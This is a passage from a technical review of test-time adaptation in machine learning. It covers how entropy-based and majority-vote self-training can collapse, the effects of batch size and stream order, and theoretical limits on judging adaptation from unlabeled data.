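Hoang and colleagues reproduced the loop in a simulation simple enough to analyze. Numbers from two classes, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, arrive in batches of ten. The classifier assigns each number to the class that fits better, then moves its estimate of each class 5% of the way toward the numbers just assigned to it. It starts with the correct estimates and stays accurate if left alone. But when they flipped 10% of the correct "class 1" labels to class 0 at every step, the estimate for class 0 drifted toward class 1 and took in more of its numbers, until it covered all the data, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.

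If $d_t$ is the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1, their bound on each step is

$$d_t-d_{t-1}\;\le\;\alpha\,p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1|-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the update rate, $p_0$ is the frequency of class 0, and $\epsilon_t$ is the share of numbers labeled 0 that really belong to class 1. When the right side is negative, the estimate must move toward the wrong class. At the start $d_{t-1}=|\mu_0-\mu_1|$, so any $\epsilon_t$ above zero is enough. Further drift requires more errors, which the drift helps cause. The bound shows that a high update rate, similar classes and frequent mistakes speed up collapse, but it can't predict whether a particular network will make those mistakes, since here the experimenters injected them.

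### Small and mixed batches

A bad batch can also do damage through batch normalization, which estimates feature means from the batch itself. With $n$ independent images, the estimate is typically off by $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, which is half a standard deviation for four images and an eighth for 64. In convolutional layers, the estimate also averages over positions within each image, which reduces the error somewhat. If a batch mixes foggy and noisy photographs, the shared mean may fit neither kind.

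Guha Majumdar and Saha measured the effect of batch size on six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severities 3 and 5, where the source model's accuracy averaged 68.51%. BN-Adapt reached 82.27% with batches of 32, 83.35% with 128 and 83.62% with 512. A batch of 32 is therefore adequate here, but adaptation can do harm when batches are much smaller. Schneider and colleagues' network did worse with adaptation than without it when batches had fewer than eight images.

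Tent's accuracy followed a different pattern, at 83.82%, 85.06% and 84.77%. In 7 of the 12 combinations of corruption and severity, it was lower with batches of 512 than with batches of 128. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer gradient steps, since 10,000 images allow 79 steps at a batch size of 128 and 20 at 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest this trade-off as an explanation, but they didn't vary the number of steps independently of batch size.

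### The order of the stream

A car's camera on a highway records mainly other cars, so the images its classifier receives are correlated in time. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why this harms adaptation. Normalization can remove the signal that identifies a class, for example when a batch contains only tumor patches, and the entropy step fits the model to a temporary mix of classes as if it were permanent.

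On shuffled CIFAR-10-C images, the best earlier method in Gong and colleagues' comparison was CoTTA, with 17.8% error. When images of the same class arrived close together, the best earlier method was LAME, which doesn't change the network's weights, with about 36% error. Gong and colleagues' own method, NOTE, had 17.6% error on the shuffled stream and 21.1% on the correlated one. Its normalization layer keeps the source statistics unless an image's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. Developers have to build this layer into the source model during training. NOTE also trains on a memory of 64 images, balanced across predicted classes, so the memory can become unbalanced when predictions are wrong.

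Hoang and colleagues tested more methods on a correlated stream from CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. On the first pass, EATA had 81.6% error and CoTTA 82.2%, against 43.5% for the source model. On shuffled images at the same severity, Guha Majumdar and Saha's version of EATA had 20.3% error, and the source model again had 43.5%. The two tests differed in more than image order. Hoang and colleagues also carried the adapted model from one corruption to the next, and Guha Majumdar and Saha's version of EATA hardly updated its parameters. Still, an operator who chose EATA based on the shuffled result could end up with a model that performs worse than the unadapted one.

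*When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) provides a cleaner test, using pairs of streams that contain the same images, one in shuffled order and one in correlated order. It compares five options: keeping the source model, updating its normalization statistics, or running Tent, DeYO or ROID. The best option differed between the two streams in 157 of 270 cases on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126, which covers photographs, clipart, paintings and sketches. On DomainNet-126, the results for the correlated streams strongly favored keeping the source model.

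The source model makes the same predictions in either order, so statistics that ignore order can't be used to tell the two orders apart. On DomainNet-126, a selector given 11 numbers on how the source model's outputs changed between successive windows of 32 images found the best option 93.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% using order-blind statistics. These stream statistics also had a large advantage on CIFAR-100-C, but it disappeared when Jhawar and Wang generated the streams at random, so they help mainly where order matters.

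### Long and recurring streams

A surveillance camera is exposed to the same lighting changes every day, but an ordinary benchmark includes each condition only once. Hoang and colleagues ran the methods through the whole correlated sequence of corruptions 20 times without resetting them between runs. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | CIFAR-10-C, visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | ImageNet-C, visit 20 |
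|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| EATA | 81.6 | 89.4 | 60.4 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 99.9 |
| ROID | 72.7 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| RDumb | 31.1 | 32.4 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.2 |

EATA would have ranked first on ImageNet-C after a single pass. RoTTA, designed for correlated streams, became worse than the source model on the seventh visit on both test sets. TRIBE seemed safe on CIFAR-10-C, but its error rose when Hoang and colleagues extended the test to 40 visits. On ImageNet-C, TRIBE's error rose from 79.8% at visit 10 to 96.5% at visit 12, so checking every few visits could have caught the failure too late.

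The collapsed RoTTA model labeled almost every animal a deer and most vehicles airplanes. Classes whose features were already close together in the source model were the most likely to merge, which fits the role of class similarity in the bound. An operator could therefore list the most vulnerable pairs before deployment and then track how often the model predicts each class.

PeTTA, Hoang and colleagues' own method, watches the features instead. For each class $y$, it compares the running mean $\hat\mu_t^y$ of the features assigned to that class with the source mean $\mu_0^y$:

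$$\gamma_t^y = 1-\exp\!\left(-(\hat\mu_t^y-\mu_0^y)^{\top}(\Sigma_0^y)^{-1}(\hat\mu_t^y-\mu_0^y)\right),$$

where $\Sigma_0^y$ holds the variances of the source features. The result is 0 when nothing has moved and approaches 1 as the features drift. PeTTA averages this over the predicted classes, multiplies the update rate by one minus the average, and strengthens the pull toward the source parameters as the average rises. If the squared distance in the exponent is 0.1 for every class, the rate stays at 90% of its normal value, and at 2 it falls to 14%. A further loss term keeps the predictions close to the source model's. On its own, that term cut the average CIFAR-10-C error over 20 visits from 42.6% to 25.4%, and the full method reached 22.8%.

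Feature drift is a more direct sign of trouble than confidence is, but useful adaptation can also move features away from the source. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to eliminate accumulated error.

A cruder remedy is to reset the model. RDumb, which restored the source model after every 1,000 images in this test, never collapsed, though it trailed PeTTA throughout. According to *RDumb* (2023), resets do little harm because the underlying method, ETA, adapts quickly to a new corruption. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when entropy or the distribution of predictions drifts, instead of on a schedule. Over nine streams of a million images each, it made a modest gain of 2 to 3 points over RDumb. Its triggers respond to unusual change, which may or may not be harmful.

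### Step sizes and thresholds

In the tissue example, the model would have misclassified the healthy patches after two batches if the step had been ten times as large, and after more than 120 if it had been a tenth the size. A lower learning rate delays the failure but also slows useful adaptation, and it prevents the failure only if the stream becomes balanced again in time.

PeTTA gives some evidence from real networks. On ImageNet-C, the version that adjusted only the pull toward the source parameters averaged 92.7% error over 20 visits. Also letting the update rate shrink lowered the error to 75.7%. Neither version included the term that ties predictions to the source model.

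Other settings can be just as damaging. *RDumb* varied the entropy threshold above which EATA discards an image. At the highest value tested, 0.7, EATA fell almost to chance accuracy on every data split, while the version with resets did not. Without target labels, users can't directly check which setting is safe for a new stream.

*RDumb* also reports that weights grow during prolonged entropy minimization. That makes sense, because doubling all of a model's logits lowers its entropy without changing its predictions. Growing weights may therefore indicate that the model is becoming more confident without learning anything, and anyone with access to the parameters can measure this growth.

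### Small losses inside a large average gain

Adaptation can also do harm without collapse. In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha compared BN-Adapt, Tent and their version of EATA with an unadapted network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Each combination had 10,000 images in batches of 200, and every method started from a fresh copy of the source model.

| | BN-Adapt | Tent | EATA |
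|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain over the source model (points) | 12.17 | 13.29 | 12.25 |
| 95% interval for the mean gain | 9.40 to 15.10 | 10.28 to 16.29 | 9.41 to 15.21 |
| Mean gain on noise (points) | 25.94 | 27.95 | 26.06 |
| Mean gain on weather effects (points) | 4.55 | 5.10 | 4.59 |
| Conditions worse than the source model | 7 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 7 of 75 |

Tent's gains were largest where the source model did worst. At severity 5, Tent raised average accuracy from 56.49% to 81.42%. On severe impulse noise, the hardest condition, it raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%. At severity 1, its average gain was 3.97 points.

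Adaptation lowered accuracy only on mild changes in appearance for which the source model was already at least 90% accurate. Every method did worse than the source model on brightness at severities 1 to 3, and on fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. BN-Adapt and EATA also lost accuracy on fog at severity 2. The losses were small. At the lowest brightness severity, for example, Tent lost 1.14 points, EATA 0.89 and BN-Adapt 0.79. This is probably because the stored statistics were still nearly right, so replacing them with estimates from 200 images introduced more error than it removed. Tent's gradient step then lowered accuracy slightly further.

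A loss of one point is far less serious than collapse but harder to notice. It could matter in a deployment where conditions are usually mild, since a benchmark average weights severe and slight corruption equally. Guha Majumdar and Saha didn't record entropy or confidence for individual images, so their results can't show whether either would have revealed the harm.

They also looked for collapse in a continuous stream of 256 batches, with six corruptions at severity 5 and no resets. When two of the corruptions returned after 160 other batches, no method had lost accuracy on them. Tent's accuracy was higher the second time, by 2 points on Gaussian noise and 0.15 points on motion blur.

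This is less reassuring than it seems. BN-Adapt recomputes its statistics for every batch and carries nothing forward, so it cannot accumulate errors. EATA's scores on both corruptions were also identical on the two occasions, as one would expect if its filter blocked almost every update. The stream therefore tested error accumulation only in Tent, and only briefly. By comparison, Hoang and colleagues' 20 visits to CIFAR-10-C come to 3 million images at 10,000 per corruption, and RoTTA didn't fall behind the source model until the seventh visit. The study with the shorter stream also used only one network and one dataset, and it did not test CoTTA or SAR.

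### Language models that learn from their own votes

The same loop can arise when a language model is rewarded for each solution that reaches its own most common answer to a question. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) when the model trains on the test questions. A model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the full reward, just as a constant classifier has zero entropy.

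Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed almost exactly that in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with 32 solutions per question. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true answers, and then collapsed. When it collapsed, the reward the model gave itself jumped. The model's outputs had become essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

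The divergence between the trained model's output distribution and the original model's rose sharply just as accuracy began to drop. Computing this divergence requires no labels. The jump in reward is also visible without labels, but anyone who treated reward as a measure of accuracy would think the model had improved.

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy did not collapse. The model settled on one answer per problem and then had little left to learn from. A model can settle on wrong answers just as stably. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 problems, where its majority answers were nearly always wrong. The share of solutions giving the most common answer approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

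However, there is good evidence that majority-vote training often works. *CoRE* (2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points from it across 42 pairs of models and benchmarks. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites an experiment in which TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on the MATH-500 benchmark from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only reinforced the original majority answers, accuracy would have stayed at 66.4%. The paper's explanation is that updates from wrong votes point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out across many questions, while updates from correct votes share a direction.

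Whether adaptation fails depends mainly on whether the model's mistakes are scattered or systematic. *CoRE* identifies the failure case as concentrated error, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. The starting model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the only combination of model and subject that stayed stable under prolonged majority-vote training was a mathematics-specialized model on mathematics. That model still collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own confidence instead.

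The way some training algorithms scale rewards makes uncertain votes more dangerous. GRPO, a common choice, subtracts the average reward in a group of solutions and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $q$ of the solutions match the majority answer, each of them receives a training weight of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

The weight is 2.65 at $q=1/8$ and 0.58 at $q=3/4$, so a solution is reinforced most strongly when the vote is weakest. In a pilot study on AMC 2023 competition problems, *Hi-TTRL* (2026) found that pseudo-labels with less than 25% support were unreliable and produced strongly amplified wrong updates. At full agreement the weight is zero, so a unanimous wrong answer persists, much as a collapsed classifier does.

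Researchers have tried to detect or delay the failure. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the leading answer changes. Neither measure needs labels, but once the vote has settled, both look the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Shafayat and colleagues fixed the pseudo-labels in advance using the original model, which stabilized training at a similar accuracy. Training only on the third of problems with the strongest original majorities also delayed the collapse considerably.

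Other checks use true answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) measures the failure directly by comparing the voting reward with the true reward. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), supplying labels for questions where the vote was wrong substantially eased collapse, but identifying those questions required the true answers. Holding back a small set of labeled problems requires fewer labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough to stop training near its peak.

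### Causes and possible signs

The signs in the last column may be worth monitoring, but most can also appear when adaptation is working or when the mix of classes has really changed.

| Cause | What happens to accuracy | What entropy or confidence shows | Label-free sign that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small batches | Can fall below the source model's | May look normal, because the model can be confident about badly normalized features | Feature means that jump from batch to batch |
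| Class-imbalanced or correlated stream | Can fall below the source model's on the first pass | Entropy can fall as the majority class takes over | Changes in the source model's outputs between successive windows |
| Long or recurring stream | Often good at first, then can decline to chance | Entropy becomes very low after collapse | Disappearing classes, drifting class features, growing weights |
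| Step too large or entropy filter too loose | Can fall quickly to chance | Entropy falls faster, which resembles faster learning | A jump in gradient size followed by a fall to near zero |
| Mild shift with an accurate source model | Falls by about a point | Not recorded in the CIFAR-10-C study; Tent lowers entropy in any case | Batch statistics close to the source statistics, so that there is little to correct |
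| Training on majority answers | Often rises, but can peak and then collapse | Agreement and self-assigned reward rise | Sudden divergence from the original model, or one answer to many different questions |

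## What unlabeled data cannot reveal

Entropy, predicted class counts, feature drift and gradient size are all computed from the inputs and the model, without the true labels. This limits what they can reveal, even in combination.

### Same slides, opposite diagnoses

Suppose two hospitals send patches from the same input distribution to the tissue model, but every patch that counts as tumor at hospital A counts as healthy at hospital B, and vice versa. No real hospitals disagree this completely, but the extreme case makes the proof short.

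1. The model's prediction depends only on the patch, so every prediction that is right at A is wrong at B. If the model's accuracy is $a$ at A, it is $1-a$ at B.
2. Unlabeled batches from A and B have the same distribution, so anything a program computes from them does too. That includes every statistic, every accuracy estimate and every adapted model.
3. Suppose an estimator returns the value $v$. Its errors at the two hospitals, $|v-a|$ and $|v-(1-a)|$, add up to at least $|2a-1|$. At one of the hospitals, the estimate is therefore off by at least $|a-\tfrac12|$.

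If the model is 90% accurate at A, any estimate of its accuracy is at least 40 points off at one hospital or the other. Collecting more patches doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how many there are.

Unlabeled data also cannot show whether an update helps or hurts. Flipping every label turns an error rate $e$ into $1-e$, which reverses the sign of the excess risk $D$. An update that lowers the error by 5 points at A therefore raises it by 5 points at B, although the unlabeled data look the same in both places.

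A more realistic disagreement causes a smaller error for the same reason. Suppose small clusters of stray cells appear in 5% of patches, only one of the two hospitals counts them as tumor, and the model labels all those patches healthy. The model's accuracy then differs by 5 percentage points between the hospitals. An estimate based only on the unlabeled patches would be the same for both, so it must be off by at least 2.5 points at one of them.

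### What an assumption has to supply

Real targets are usually related to the source. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved how strong an assumption about that relation must be to make target accuracy identifiable. Perfect knowledge of the source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the target's input distribution $p_t(x)$ determines the target accuracy of every possible classifier if and only if the assumption leaves a single possible label rule $p_t(y\mid x)$.

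One direction is easy, because anyone who knows the label rule can average a classifier's errors over the target inputs. For the other direction, suppose that two rules $p$ and $p'$ both remain possible. Build a classifier that answers "healthy" wherever $p$ gives tumor a higher probability than $p'$ does, and "tumor" wherever $p$ gives it a lower one. Its error is higher under $p$ than under $p'$ by

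$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\big|\,p(\text{tumor}\mid x)-p'(\text{tumor}\mid x)\,\big|.$$

The available data fit both rules equally well, so nobody can tell which error is the true one. The theorem covers all classifiers at once, but a particular model may have the same accuracy under both rules, so its accuracy can be identifiable even when the rule isn't.

Covariate shift and label shift can each fix the rule. Under covariate shift, the target has the same rule as the source, and someone can compute the target error by reweighting source mistakes according to how common each input has become. Under label shift, the weights depend on how common each class has become:

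$$R_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{p_s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\right], \qquad R_{\text{lab}}=\mathbb{E}_{p_s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\right].$$

The same data can fit both assumptions. Garg and colleagues show this with two bell curves whose proportions change, but a simpler example with two appearances, dark and pale, also shows it. Suppose half of the source patches contain tumor, and 90% of tumor patches and 30% of healthy ones look dark. The model calls every dark patch tumor, so it is wrong on dark healthy patches (15% of all patches) and pale tumor patches (5%), for a source error of 20%. At the new hospital, 36% of patches look dark, down from 60%.

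Under covariate shift, dark patches get a weight of $0.36/0.60=0.6$ and pale ones $0.64/0.40=1.6$. The error is $0.15\times0.6+0.05\times1.6$, or 17%. Under label shift, if 36% of patches are dark, only 10% contain tumor, so tumor patches get a weight of $0.10/0.50=0.2$ and healthy ones $0.90/0.50=1.8$. The error is then $0.15\times1.8+0.05\times0.2$, or 28%. We can't tell from the unlabeled patches whether the model has improved slightly or become much worse.

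Garg and colleagues' claim that the two errors differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. If 80% of tumor patches and 20% of healthy ones looked dark, the error would be 20% under both assumptions, regardless of the new share of dark patches. Their conclusion still holds because it needs only one classifier whose errors differ.

Unlabeled data can still rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the share of dark patches must lie between 30% and 90%, so if only 20% look dark at a hospital, some other change must have occurred. Covariate shift is harder to refute because it allows the input distribution to change in any way. But it keeps the label rule the same only for inputs that also occur in the source data. A training set of clean photographs contains almost no foggy ones to reweight, so the reweighting formula is of little use on ImageNet-C, even though the corruptions don't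 change the labels.

This line of work goes back at least to *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010), which studies what a learner has to assume when it has labeled training data but only unlabeled target data. One assumption it considers is that the two input distributions are close. The opposite hospitals show that this is not enough. If A is the source and B is the target, the distance between the input distributions is zero, yet a model trained at A is wrong at B almost everywhere. Another assumption in the paper, that some available classifier has low error on both distributions, would rule out this case.

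### From estimating accuracy to choosing an action

An operator may only need to know whether to adapt and with which method, which can be easier to determine than accuracy. Suppose the source model and the adapted model both call the disputed clusters of cells healthy. The dispute then leaves each model's accuracy uncertain by 5 points, but it does not affect the excess risk because both models make the same predictions on those cells.

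In September 2026, Jhawar and Wang asked when unlabeled evidence is enough for this choice. They start with a fixed set of actions, including keeping the source model. A deployment $\theta$ is a target distribution and the way the inputs arrive, including batch size and order. For each deployment, $\mathcal{A}^*(\theta)$ is the set of actions with the lowest risk. The person or program that chooses an action, called the selector, sees only a summary of the unlabeled inputs, such as the average entropy.

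Let $Q$ be the probability distribution of that summary, and let $\Theta(Q)$ be the set of deployments under consideration that would produce it. Jhawar and Wang call the best action identifiable from $Q$ when at least one action $a$ is best in all of these deployments, meaning that $a \in \mathcal{A}^*(\theta)$ for every $\theta \in \Theta(Q)$. The selector can then choose that action and lose nothing. Otherwise, every choice is worse than the best one in at least one of these deployments. The definition assumes that the selector knows $Q$ exactly, so it does not account for the additional error from estimating $Q$ on a finite sample.

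Suppose two equally likely deployments produce the same distribution of evidence but have different best actions. The selector's choice depends only on the evidence, so it chooses the first deployment's best action with the same probability $q$ in both. It chooses the second deployment's best action with probability at most $1-q$. Its average chance of being right is at most $\tfrac12(q+1-q)=\tfrac12$, so it is wrong at least half the time. If the risk of every wrong choice exceeds that of the best action by at least $\Delta$, the average excess, called the regret, is at least $\Delta/2$.

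Jhawar and Wang give an example of two deployments with the same three kinds of input in the same proportions. In one, keeping the source model gives 56.25% error and adapting it gives 25%. In the other, keeping it gives 21% and adapting it gives 52.75%. No selector that uses only the inputs can have an average regret below 15.6 points across the two deployments.

The bound of one half depends on the equal odds. If adapting were best in nine out of ten deployments, an operator who always adapted would be right 90% of the time without looking at any data. Experience with similar deployments can therefore help an operator decide whether to adapt, even if the current inputs can't.

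Usually the evidence differs a little between deployments. Total variation, written TV, measures how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With equal odds again,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong action})\;\ge\;\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}(Q_0,Q_1)}{2}.$$

For example, suppose the only evidence is a warning light that comes on in 70% of the cases where adaptation would do harm and 10% of the cases where it would help. The total variation distance between the two kinds of case is 0.6, so the lower bound on the average error rate is 20%. An operator who adapts only when the light is off is wrong in 30% of the harmful cases and 10% of the helpful ones, which averages 20%. A larger neural network given only the same light couldn't lower that average.

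Jhawar and Wang acknowledge that these arguments come from classical decision theory. Their contribution is to apply them to actions that depend on the batch, where the best action can reverse even in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### Keeping or moving a threshold

Suppose the tissue model gives each patch a single score. Scores average 2 for tumor patches and −2 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the classes are equally common. The source model classifies every patch that scores above zero as tumor and has an error rate of 2.3%.

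A change of stain then adds the same amount $\delta$ to every score. The operator can keep the threshold at zero or recenter it, which means moving it to the average score of $n$ unlabeled patches. If the class means are $\pm\mu$, the standard deviation is $\sigma$, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, keeping the threshold has the risk

$$R_K(\delta)=\tfrac12\,\Phi\big((\delta-\mu)/\sigma\big)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\big(-(\delta+\mu)/\sigma\big).$$

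The first term covers healthy patches called tumor, and the second covers missed tumors.

Recentering removes $\delta$ but adds sampling error, because the average of $n$ scores isn't exactly the true average. The variance of this error is $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/n$. In both cases a misplaced threshold raises the risk roughly in proportion to the square of its displacement. The two risks are therefore equal when $\delta^2$ is about $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/n$, which gives a critical shift of

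$$\delta_c(n)\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Jhawar and Wang prove that there is exactly one such crossing for every batch size. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, it lies at about $\sqrt5/\sqrt n$, or 0.22 for 100 patches. Recentering is better than keeping the threshold only for shifts larger than this. Four fifths of the sampling variance comes from the random mix of tumor and healthy patches in the batch (the $\mu^2$ term), and the rest comes from variation within each class.

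Near the crossing, the choice of whether to recenter makes little difference. With 100 patches, recentering does about a quarter of a point worse when there is no shift, but about 5.5 points better at $\delta=1$. If a shift always moved every score equally, recentering would be a sensible precaution.

But the average score also rises when tumors become more common. If it has risen from 0 to 1, the stain may have added 1 to every score. Or the scores of each class may be unchanged, averaging 2 for tumor patches and -2 for the others, while tumors now make up 75% of patches, since $2\times0.75-2\times0.25=1$. The table gives the error rates when there are enough patches to know the average exactly.

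| What raised the average score to 1 | Keep the threshold at 0 (%) | Recenter it to 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every score rose by 1 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Tumors rose from 50% to 75% of patches | 2.3 | 11.9 |

In the second row, recentering moves the threshold in the wrong direction. When tumors are more common, a borderline patch is more likely to contain one, so the best threshold falls to −0.27, where the error is 1.9%. Since wrongly recentering adds more error than wrongly keeping the old threshold, an operator who knows only the average should recenter only if a change of stain is at least 63% likely.

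The average doesn't distinguish the two changes, but other statistics of the same scores would. After the change of stain, the variance is 5 and a histogram would show two equal peaks. After the change in tumor frequency, the variance is 4 and the peaks would have a 3-to-1 imbalance. For the opposite hospitals, however, no statistic of the inputs would reveal a difference.

Recentering resembles BN-Adapt, which also replaces a stored mean with one from the new data. This explains why a change in class frequencies can make BN-Adapt harmful, but Jhawar and Wang intend the one-dimensional model only for studying the trade-off. The critical shift of 0.22 does not apply directly to a network with millions of parameters.

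### The same images in another order

A summary can also leave out the order of the images. Jhawar and Wang compared matched pairs of streams that contained the same images in different orders. In most pairs, the best action differed between the two streams, so no summary that ignores order could identify it for both. Their full tests covered 675 deployments from CIFAR-100-C (15 corruptions, three severities, five kinds of stream and three random seeds) and 90 deployments of 2,000 images each from DomainNet-126.

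The researchers then trained selectors on different kinds of evidence. The training data came from deployments where they had used labels to find the best action. Each selector then had to choose an action for a different deployment without access to its labels. One competitor was MORPHEUS, which predicts the best adaptation method from the source model's entropy or the geometry of its features.

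| Evidence | CIFAR-100-C: regret (points) | CIFAR-100-C: best action chosen (%) | DomainNet-126: regret (points) | DomainNet-126: best action chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always keep the source model | 4.98 | 50.2 | 1.93 | 45.6 |
| MORPHEUS, entropy | 4.14 | 53.0 | 4.89 | 46.7 |
| MORPHEUS, better geometry version | 1.17 | 67.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Detailed order-blind statistics | 1.25 | 65.0 | 1.93 | 45.6 |
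| Statistics that keep order | 0.31 | 76.6 | 0.03 | 93.3 |

The difference is clearest in the 82 CIFAR-100-C pairs that the study classes as strong reversals. The order-aware selector changed its choice in 92.7% of them and had an average regret of 0.09 points. The MORPHEUS selectors never changed theirs, as the theory predicts, and their regrets ranged from 2.87 to 6.19 points.

A simple rule matches the near-perfect 93.3% result on DomainNet-126: keep the source model on correlated streams and run ROID on shuffled ones. The source model was best in all 36 correlated streams and ROID was best in 48 of the 54 shuffled ones, so the rule is right in 84 of 90 cases. The test therefore shows that a few statistics can detect correlation, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about harder choices.

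Richer evidence also didn't always help. On the randomly generated CIFAR-100-C streams, the order-aware selector had a regret of 0.34 points, slightly worse than the two geometry versions of MORPHEUS at 0.21 and 0.29. On DomainNet-126, adding the order-blind statistics to a summary of 11 order-aware numbers didn't improve results at three of the four window sizes tested. The selector also did worse on new kinds of deployment. When trained without transfers from clipart, it had a regret of 1.17 points on them, compared with 2.52 for always keeping the source model.

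The best action can also depend on batch size. In a subset of the CIFAR-100-C deployments, the best action for batches of 20 images differed from the best action for batches of 200 in half of cases, and the best action for batches of 100 differed in 17%. An operator therefore has to identify which features of a deployment could change the best action and check that the evidence includes them, since collecting more statistics that omit them doesn't help.

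### How quickly a model can recover

So far the target distribution has been fixed. When it changes over the stream, a method may adapt successfully and still spend most of its time catching up. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how long catching up takes.

They consider methods that reduce a label-free training loss $\psi$, such as entropy, in the hope of also reducing the true loss $\ell$. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters at step $t$, and let $\theta_t^\star$ be the parameters near the source model that minimize $\psi$ on the current target. The quantity they track is

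$$\mathcal{E}_t=\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\theta_t^\star),$$

the true loss beyond that of the model the method is heading toward. The recovery complexity $\tau(\epsilon,\delta)$ is the number of batches after a shift until the probability that $\mathcal{E}_t$ exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most $\delta$ and stays there. Here $\delta$ is a failure probability and no longer a shift in scores.

$\mathcal{E}_t$ can reach zero while the adapted model is worse than the source model, because the baseline is the model with the lowest entropy, which may itself be bad. Recovery complexity doesn't detect this, since it measures only how fast a method reaches that baseline.

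The link to the true loss comes from an assumption called alignment:

$$\langle\nabla\psi_t,\nabla\ell_t\rangle\;\ge\;\alpha\,\|\nabla\ell_t\|^2-\zeta.$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that lowering the label-free loss lowers the true loss more effectively, and $\zeta$ allows for some mismatch. With perfect alignment ($\zeta=0$), the bounds for a batch size of $B$ are

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{C}{B\alpha^2\epsilon}\right)\;\le\;\tau\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{C}{B\alpha^2\epsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta_W+\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right),$$

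where $\Delta_W$ limits the size of the shift and $C$ grows with the correlation between successive inputs. The lower bound applies to any method that sees only noisy batch gradients of $\psi$. The upper bound applies to a simple one that takes a single gradient step per batch.

Recovery therefore takes about four times as many batches when the alignment is halved, and twice as many when the batch size is halved. In a simulation with batches of 16, Zhou and colleagues measured recovery times of 77 batches at an alignment of $\alpha=0.1$ and 19 at $\alpha=0.2$. Correlation between inputs has the same effect as a smaller batch. If the dependence between inputs shrinks by a factor of four with each step, the formula gives $C=5$, and a batch of 200 images may carry no more information than 40 independent ones.

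Over a stream of $T$ batches with $K$ shifts, the share of time that $\mathcal{E}_t$ spends above the target is at most about $\delta+(K+1)\tau/T$. With $\delta=5\%$, a recovery time of $\tau=20$ batches and 9 shifts in 10,000 batches, this bound is 7%. With 249 shifts it is 55%, which is too weak to be much use. The theorem assumes that the method recovers within each stretch between shifts, and $\epsilon$ must be large enough to absorb any gradual drift within a stretch.

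Other demanding assumptions are that the label-free loss curves upward like a bowl around a single minimum and that the updates never leave that region. Entropy doesn't have this shape everywhere, since the entropy of a two-class prediction peaks at a logit of zero and falls on both sides.

The result on mismatch is also weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Zhou and colleagues say that no algorithm can guarantee recovery when $\zeta$ is too large, but they prove only that a small $\zeta$ is sufficient for their upper bound. Their lower bound on the recovery time actually falls as $\zeta$ grows.

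The alignment between Tent's gradient and the gradient of the true loss depends on the labels, because for a given prediction the true gradient changes sign with the diagnosis while Tent's stays the same. At the opposite hospitals, the same update can therefore be well aligned at A and badly aligned at B.

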